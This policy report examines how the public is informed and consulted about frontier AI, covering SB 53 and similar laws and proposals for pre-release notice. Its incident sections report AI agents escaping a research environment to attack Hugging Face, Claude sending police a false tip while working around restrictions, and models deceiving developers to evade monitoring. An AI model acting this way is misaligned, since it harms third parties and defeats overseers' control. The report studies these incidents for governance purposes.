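# Public Consultation and Public Information in the Governance of Advanced AI

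## What it means to inform and consult the public about advanced AI

Public information and public consultation both open decisions about advanced AI to people outside the companies and governments that make them. Informing the public means telling people what AI systems exist and what risks those systems carry, while consulting the public means asking people what should happen next. The decisions concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including ones not yet released. Developers, the companies and other bodies that train these systems, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

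Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers centrally make most of the consequential design choices about AI, although the effects spread across society. Governments set some of the rules through disclosure statutes such as California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reviews that statute's first year.

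### The decisions behind one model

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a useful example of when decisions about informing and consulting the public arise, because its early history is unusually well documented.

A developer first decides to build a model, then picks data, sets objectives and commits computing power to a training run, the long computation in which the model learns. Bachmann and colleagues treat "should anyone build this?" as the earliest point at which the public could have a say, before the choices about data, architecture and objectives. Anthropic made these choices itself for Mythos Preview, before the public knew that the model existed. It works under a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework (a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk). According to Anthropic's *System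 Card* (2026) for the model, risk assessments under this policy inform whether a training run should continue.

Anthropic next began using the model internally, on February 24. Early signs in training had suggested that it would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's systems. So, for the first time, staff spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) before colleagues could use it widely. Employees came to rely on it heavily for coding and generating data, according to a separate risk report from Anthropic.

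The public found out by accident thirty days later. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a searchable public data store. One was a draft announcement of Mythos, with a warning about its cybersecurity risks. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model, which some customers could already access.

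Outsiders still depend on unofficial channels for news of unreleased models. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and such reporting is possible only if insiders choose to talk. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

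Anthropic also made the release decision. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company chose not to offer it for general use. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Anthropic pointed out in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restraint. External testers, including government bodies, had examined the model, so some authorities knew a good deal about it before the public did. Anthropic used the testers' results in its own risk assessment.

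Anthropic gave the public its account on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. It put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but higher than for previous models" and described rare cases of its models taking forbidden actions. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the timing, pointing out that launch partners had the model weeks before the announcement. It argues that the duty to publish a risk discussion arose when those partners got access, since a mishap at one of them could have spread across the internet. The dispute is over what counts as public deployment, a term that Anthropic applies to its own releases. Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use with added safeguards and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners.

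Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping development. Pacing rules apply across models rather than to a single one. One company can slow itself, but a limit on all companies needs a government or an agreement among rivals. Pacing proposals multiplied with the 2026 calls to slow development. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) describes a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which a developer would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require public access to the model during the wait.

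The US federal government has so far asked AI developers for notice and let them decide how fast to move. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review was voluntary and gave officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August, many details of the process were still confidential (Tucker, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House finished its testing framework that month but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

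### Informing, consulting and deciding

"Involving the public" can mean at least three things, which differ in how much say the public has in a decision. Informing, as the Mythos Preview system card did, gives people facts but no formal part in what follows. In a consultation, a decision-maker asks for people's views but still makes the decision. Anthropic would have consulted the public if it had invited comments on the release before making its decision. The public decides only when the decision-maker must carry out the public's choice even if it disagrees.

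The best-known attempt to sort such practices came from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, and she had watched cities claim the support of poor residents for plans that those residents had barely seen. She ranked participation on eight rungs, by how much power citizens have over the result:

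1. Manipulation
2. Therapy
3. Informing
4. Consultation
5. Placation
6. Partnership
7. Delegated power
8. Citizen control

Arnstein classed manipulation and therapy as nonparticipation, because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" people. She classed informing, consultation and placation as tokenism, because citizens may hear and speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Consultation can be empty, as at a meeting in New Haven where officials asked a hostile crowd for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. One observer compared this to "asking who favors motherhood". Real power starts at partnership. In Philadelphia, residents forced the city to rewrite its application for federal money, and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and a right to hold up plans until the two sides had negotiated their differences.

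The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body, views the lower rungs more favourably. Its *Spectrum of Public Participation* (2022) has five levels, each with a promise from the organiser to the public: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. At "inform", the organiser promises only to keep people informed. At "consult", it also promises to listen, to acknowledge concerns and to report how public input influenced the decision. A body that collects comments but never explains what it did with them breaks that last promise. At "involve", the organiser promises that the options under discussion will reflect people's concerns, and at "collaborate", that their advice will shape the decision "to the maximum extent possible". At "empower", the promise is "We will implement what you decide."

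Arnstein wanted citizens to climb the ladder of participation, whereas IAP2 holds that different levels are legitimate for different goals, deadlines and resources. Organizing Engagement adds in *Spectrum of Public Participation* that handing over a decision can go wrong when the decision needs specialised expertise or when the people who receive it lack the means to manage it. The guide also criticises IAP2's spectrum for depicting each level only at its best and leaving out broken promises. When IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* gathered practitioners' views on a revision, participants asked for stronger promises and a rethink of the words "consult" and "empower".

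### Levels of democracy for AI

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) adapted these ideas to AI. Its Democracy Levels framework is modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It starts from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or regulator that can decide alone, and tracks how much of its power passes to a democratic process. The level can vary by decision, so a developer could put model releases at level 2 and the rules for a model's behaviour at level 4.

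| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the authority decides alone | Anthropic's decision on releasing Mythos Preview |
| 1 | Recommends; the authority interprets the advice as it wishes | Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI; Meta's Community Forums |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | Hypothetical: Collective Constitutional AI with criteria for accepting or rejecting the results set beforehand |
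| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Hypothetical: the same exercise with a binding commitment to adopt the results |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a stated condition occurs, without waiting for an invitation | Rulings on individual posts by Meta's Oversight Board |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes run | Hypothetical: public bodies decide when to reopen the rules on persuasion by AI |

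Mythos Preview's placement at level 0 follows from the definitions, while the other examples come from Ovadya and colleagues. In Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system. Anthropic merged duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one clause in training a model that it deployed. The exercise reached only level 1 because Anthropic decided what to use.

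The level 4 example is a weak fit for frontier AI, since the Oversight Board rules on social media posts. A high level also does not by itself make a process good, because binding an authority to a badly made decision can do harm. The board's rulings bind Meta, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public, whereas the Community Forums aim to be representative but only advise. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge the quality of a process separately from its level, asking, for example, whether participants are well informed and whether the process can withstand manipulation.

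The three schemes don't all use "informing" in the same sense. For Arnstein and IAP2, it means that officials give citizens information, whereas at level 1 of the AI framework, the public's advice informs the authority. Level 1 is therefore a form of consultation, and a developer that publishes everything it knows but asks nobody's opinion remains at level 0.

### Reasons for and against public involvement

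Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest moral case for sharing a decision when the decision affects third parties who cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Their examples include the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release.

The usual argument for public consultation is that it adds legitimacy, because people have better reason to accept the use of power over them if they had a part in authorising it. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) cites experimental work by Arras and Braun in which inclusive consultation made regulation more legitimate.

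Outsiders also know things that experts do not. Arnstein recounts that planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that the storekeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Developers profit from the systems whose risks they assess, and public scrutiny can check their judgement. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *A democratic vision for AI governance and safety* compares AI with medicine and nuclear power and warns that letting industry define safety measures "risks ceding democratic sovereignty".

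Opponents answer that most people know too little to judge. Ter-Minassian reports the French writer Klein's argument that evidence and method, not majorities, establish scientific truth. Media coverage also distorts the subject by exaggerating the threats in some places and the benefits in others.

A second worry is delay, because AI advances faster than democratic bodies deliberate, and some decisions cannot wait for them. Ovadya and colleagues describe a related fear that democracies that stop to consult will lose ground to countries that do not.

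Organised groups may capture a public consultation. Ter-Minassian reports that activists lobbied members near the venue of France's 2019 climate convention, a citizens' assembly of 150 people. Arnstein lists a similar objection to community control, that local opportunists can exploit their neighbours as readily as outsiders did.

Consultation can also leak secrets. A developer must describe an unreleased model to ask people about it, and the description may help rivals or attackers. This is an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

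### Why information and consultation need each other

Arnstein noticed that in survey after survey, poor mothers asked most often for small playgrounds. Most did not know what else was available. They asked for something small in the hope of getting it, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. The surveys recorded their answers correctly but were a poor guide to what they wanted.

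The same difficulty is greater in consultation about frontier AI. In early March 2026, a pollster could have asked Americans whether developers should use highly capable hacking systems internally before telling anyone. Respondents would have thought the question was speculative, though Anthropic's staff were already using such a system, Mythos Preview. Only the few people who knew about the model could have asked about it specifically.

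Informing people is also inadequate if they have no way to influence the decision. Arnstein thought that telling people their rights and options could be the most important first step towards real participation. But officials often supplied the facts late and gave residents no way to reply or bargain. At one meeting in Providence, Black residents objected that a plan put four playgrounds in the white district and two in theirs. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs that most of them could not follow, and the residents endorsed the plan.

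Disclosure to the public does more when someone with power has a reason to respond. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift in the US policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. The timing is consistent with the announcement having pushed officials to act, though other events may have contributed. The officials then produced a framework but kept it out of public view. In October, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, but could not establish which models it covered or who had access to the text.

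## Laws that make developers publish safety information

Three US states have passed laws that make developers publish safety information, while the federal testing framework stays out of public view. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. All of them require disclosure, which means giving information about a model, a risk or an incident to people outside the developer. Some disclosures go to the public, but most of what developers must report about incidents and unreleased models goes only to an authority.

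### Who must comply with SB 53

The law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full, covers developers of "frontier models". These are general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer falls under the law as soon as it starts such a training run.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. Smaller developers must report serious incidents and, when they release a model, publish basic facts such as its intended uses and supported languages. A fixed computing threshold can go out of date, so California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, with the first due by January 2027.

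SB 53 requires developers to assess and report only "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would also have to contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore does not require developers to assess the risk of job losses, or of a fraud that costs its victims $10 million.

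### What the public can read

A large developer must publish its safety framework on its website. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability that trigger a duty such as disclosure or stronger safeguards, and what the developer does when a model may pose a catastrophic risk. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the risks of using a model inside the company, and the protection of model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run it.

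SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it as long as it publishes any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. But a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. This makes promises that used to be voluntary binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

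A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

"Deploy" here covers more than general release. It includes making a model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The argument over when Anthropic owed the public a risk discussion of Mythos Preview therefore depends on why its partners had early access. Giving them access was deployment if they were mainly using the model to defend their own software, but not if they were mainly evaluating it for Anthropic. If it was deployment, the risk discussion was due when access began. Anthropic's own earlier use of the model was not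 deployment in either case.

SB 53 lets developers redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't provide for routine checks on whether redactions are justified.

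### What only the state sees

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose and report to the office. The summaries are confidential, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know. An assessment of Mythos Preview's internal use could therefore have reached the state before the public knew anything about the model.

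Incident reports are confidential too. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
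- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Under SB 53, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a reportable incident. The law's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers thefts of weights that cause only property damage.

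California's public records law normally lets residents request government documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports. The legislature reasoned that publishing them might threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. Officials may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Starting in January 2027, the public will get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Until then, the public has no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

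Lawmakers settled on this degree of secrecy late. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill's final amendments removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final law doesn't include the yearly outside audits that were in an earlier version. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, those audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

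Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is now at most $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as large, and a smaller share for bigger companies. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident faces no fine under it.

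### New York, Illinois and the European Union

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, and she had already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's SB 53. They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that developers must also file disclosures. The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm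 Wiley.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law's main novelty, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and starts in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The bill that the legislature passed also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight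 Requirements*).

The EU relies more on its regulator. Its AI Act places safety duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

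A developer that follows the code gives the European Commission's AI Office its framework and, when it brings a model to market, a report on that model's risks. It publishes only summaries of these documents, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It also reports incidents to the AI Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

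| Law | In force | Main safety documents | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Public, with redactions | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Public | 72 hours | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Public | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | To the regulator; summaries public where necessary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Regulator; external evaluators for many models |

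European regulators can therefore read much that Californian officials never receive, but the public is likely to find more in the documents that California requires. The EU rules clearly require more when a model's weights are stolen, since the developer must report the theft to the AI Office within five days even if nobody is hurt.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing.

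The police did not know about the submission until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic published its own account two days after telling them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases it had found into four groups, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

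None of SB 53's conditions for reporting an incident appears to be met. The duty to report covers only frontier models, and Haiku 4.5 may fall below the computing threshold because it belongs to Anthropic's line of small models. Even if it is above the threshold, nobody was hurt, no weights leaked and the damage was far below $1 billion. Claude did give false information to the police, but the law covers only deception aimed at the developer.

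The other duties would not have revealed the tip either. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, but Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in 2025, before the law took effect. The law also doesn't require developers to update the report when a model later misbehaves. Internal-use summaries deal with catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could have left the tip out, and the public could not have read them. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. In the EU, a tip that ended up in a spam folder would be hard to describe as serious harm.

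SB 53 could have applied only indirectly, if Anthropic had promised in its safety framework to publish cases like this and then broken that promise. But Anthropic presents the October report as part of an effort to publish more often than it has committed to. Its existing commitments are to publish a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months.

If Anthropic had not come forward, the public would probably have learned nothing. The police had the tip, but no reason to connect it with an AI company. An employee might have told a newspaper about the false tip, but SB 53 would not have protected that disclosure. Its protections cover staff whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical incidents, and only when they go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must also reasonably believe that there is a catastrophic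 danger or a breach of the law.

Voluntary disclosure also let Anthropic decide how much to reveal. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. Outsiders therefore have little evidence to test the judgement that the impact was minimal. The report is still useful, because the harm from a single spam message is a poor measure of how serious the underlying behaviour could be. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to a tendency to work around a restriction when the model cannot finish a task. The same tendency could do serious damage in a more capable model with more access, but SB 53 makes most incidents reportable only once someone has been hurt or the damage is enormous.

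### How the attack on Hugging Face became public

A far more serious event in the same month also fell below California's threshold. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) ran on experimental OpenAI models and reached the internet from the company's research environment.

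OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. The public then found out from press coverage and OpenAI's statements. SB 53 had no part in this. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Losing control of a model is reportable only if someone dies or is injured, and a cyberattack that hurts nobody is reportable only if it does more than $1 billion of damage. If the attack had met the threshold, OpenAI would have had to report it confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

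California found out more by using older legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The caption of his complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

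OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho's outlet that the state should have stuck with his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

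A lower threshold would not have solved the problem of detection, because SB 53's 15 days run from when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI did not discover this one by itself. Anthropic had a similar difficulty. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

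Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity, and published them in July. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation group, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The fourth case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, although the company was looking for such cases by the end of that period, and it surfaced because an outside group was due to see the records. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they identify critical incidents, but lets them decide how thoroughly to search.

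### Whether developers comply

The clearest public dispute over compliance so far concerns OpenAI's Astra models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released the models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for the danger of losing control of a model. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation in September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. If the group is right, OpenAI may have breached its duties to include required summaries in its transparency report and to follow its own framework.

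This is how the law's supporters would hope public disclosure works. The Midas Project, which had no inside access or legal powers, was able to compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had published because both were public. But only the Attorney General can take the matter to court. This kind of comparison also works only for missing documents, since an outsider can spot a missing assessment much more easily than a wrong one.

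The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on how much they publish, gave an average of about 40 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may come from a harder test, because the criteria changed between the two editions. The index also covers many subjects outside SB 53, such as training data. The scores suggest that voluntary openness was not improving. Since they date from just before the law took effect, they can serve as a baseline but can't show what the law has done.

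### Disclosing intentions and verifying them

Critics of SB 53 object that it makes developers disclose their intentions without anyone verifying them. A framework is a plan, and a transparency report is the developer's own summary of its tests. The report must state how far outside evaluators took part, but the developer could truthfully say that none did. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. But the Attorney General would need evidence held mostly by the developer to prove a violation. If California's allegations against OpenAI are correct, a member of the public reading the company's assurances about its testing would have had no way to tell that they were wrong.

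The reply is that legislators do not yet know enough to write good detailed rules, and that disclosure will supply the evidence they need. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Several people behind this analysis have close ties to its subject. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

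The first year only partly supports this reply. New York and Illinois built on California's law, copying much of its design but setting shorter deadlines and, in Illinois, requiring audits. But the Hugging Face attack, probably the most instructive incident of the year, produced no mandatory report. Officials learned about it from the victim, OpenAI's statements and a subpoena. The verification promised by "trust but verify" is still mostly an aspiration, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and build up its capacity to evaluate models.

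Illinois will be the first of the three states to require verification, through audits. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law, which largely means whether it follows its own framework. If a developer sets its capability thresholds so high that no model ever reaches them, it could still pass the audit every year. Identifying that problem would require the authority to judge the thresholds themselves, which is closer to the power the EU has given its AI Office.

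## Telling the public about major progress before release

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, but a company may use a model internally for weeks or months before that, or never release it at all. In that time, a thief could steal the weights, and the model itself could do harm. A misaligned model might, for example, start running inside the company without permission or try to corrupt the training of its successor, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo adds that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

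Tying disclosure to release also encourages haste, because companies are usually in a hurry to launch and staff who must finish a safety document first have little time to do it well. A developer that doesn't want to disclose can also delay doing so by not releasing its best model. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies should at least test a model for dangerous capabilities before staff use it widely, and called for better ways to reassure outsiders about unreleased models.

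### How far internal models run ahead

The best-documented gap between a model's first internal use and its announcement is still the six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal use as normal for frontier developers. Comparable dates for later models are scarce, so outsiders can't say with confidence how long the gap was at the end of 2026.

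A gap of the same length between internal use and release may also hide more progress than it used to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems are getting better at building their successors. If progress is now twice as fast, six weeks of internal use hides as much as twelve weeks did before. Amodei was arguing for slower development, but he was also describing his own company, whose internal models he can see and the public cannot.

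A few outsiders have seen more than the public has. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study that covered one month and examined the risks from AI agents the companies were using internally.

### Announcing a capability without explaining it

In October 2024, soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo made the first full proposal for telling the public about unreleased models. Ball was a policy analyst and Kokotajlo a former OpenAI researcher, and they disagreed about the bill. They set out what they did agree on in FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It has four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

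1. A developer tells the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability. It does not have to explain how it got there.
2. Developers publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI in its model spec.
3. Developers publish their safety cases, with redactions where necessary. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. No regulator would have to approve it, but scientists and the public could look for mistakes.
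4. The law protects employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law, along the lines of the final version of SB 1047.

The first measure would make a developer's results public while letting it keep its methods secret. Companies tend to keep both secret, but voters and legislators mainly need to know the result, while rivals would gain most from knowing the method, such as a new training technique. Ball and Kokotajlo would also let the federal government's AI Safety Institute make the announcement, so that the developer could stay anonymous.

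Their main argument is that the leading companies had all called for society to set AI policy through democratic deliberation, but people can't deliberate about systems they have never heard of. A badly informed public might pass harmful laws, or do nothing when action is needed. Ball and Kokotajlo also thought it conceivable that a company could build a world-changing system almost entirely in secret, with only the company and perhaps a few senior officials knowing about it. Ball and Kokotajlo call this imbalance of power "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

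California has since passed a law, SB 53, that covers parts of this programme, including whistleblower protection. But developers send their assessments of internal use to state officials in confidence, so the law does not give the public the notice that Ball and Kokotajlo put first.

### Thresholds, checks and deadlines

Any rule of this kind needs a capability threshold. Ball and Kokotajlo would use the thresholds in each developer's own safety plan, so the government wouldn't have to define "major capability" in a fast-moving field. But a developer could then avoid giving notice by setting its thresholds very high. Even if a developer sets them honestly, they may be so few and so far apart that a model could improve a great deal without crossing one.

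A rule could instead require a developer to report any internal model that is clearly more capable than its best public model once staff have used it for, say, 30 days. The developer could not avoid this duty by rewriting its safety framework, but it could dispute what "clearly more capable" means.

Someone also has to check what developers report. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer must give notice once it observes the capability itself, so a company that has not run the right test has nothing to report. A company might also exaggerate the power of an unreleased model to attract investors. Government testers or independent evaluators could catch both problems, but only if they have access to the model before its release.

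If Anthropic had given immediate notice when it began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, the public would have learned about the model six weeks before the company announced it, rather than one week before with a quarterly report on March 31. Quarterly reporting gives staff time to interpret ambiguous results and reveals less about upcoming products. But last quarter's report is a fair guide to this quarter's risks only if models change slowly enough, and that becomes less likely as AI speeds up AI research.

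Keeping the developer anonymous reduces the burden on it but makes the notice less useful. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so journalists and rivals would soon start guessing, and each denial would leave fewer candidates. If the developer's identity did stay secret, nobody outside government could compare its conduct with its published promises or ask its executives what they planned to do.

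### A model that can automate AI research

Suppose a developer's safety framework sets a threshold for automating AI research, which a model crosses if it completes, without help, projects that take the company's own researchers a month. On March 2, tests show that a new internal model can do this. The developer informs a federal agency, which publishes a notice the next day without naming the developer.

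| What people would want to know | What the notice would tell them |
|---|---|
| Has any developer reached this capability? | Yes, and on what date |
| Which developer? | Nothing, unless it gives up anonymity |
| How did it train the model? | Nothing |
| Is the model now helping to build its successor? | Nothing, because the threshold concerns ability and not use |
| How much faster is the company's research going? | Nothing |
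| Are the safeguards good enough? | Nothing; that would take a safety case |

Even this little information could change the political debate. Legislators could hold hearings on a system that exists, and pollsters could ask about it without describing something that sounds like science fiction. But the notice would have to describe the threshold in general terms, because the exact wording would reveal which company's framework it came from. Readers would therefore struggle to judge how impressive or worrying the result was.

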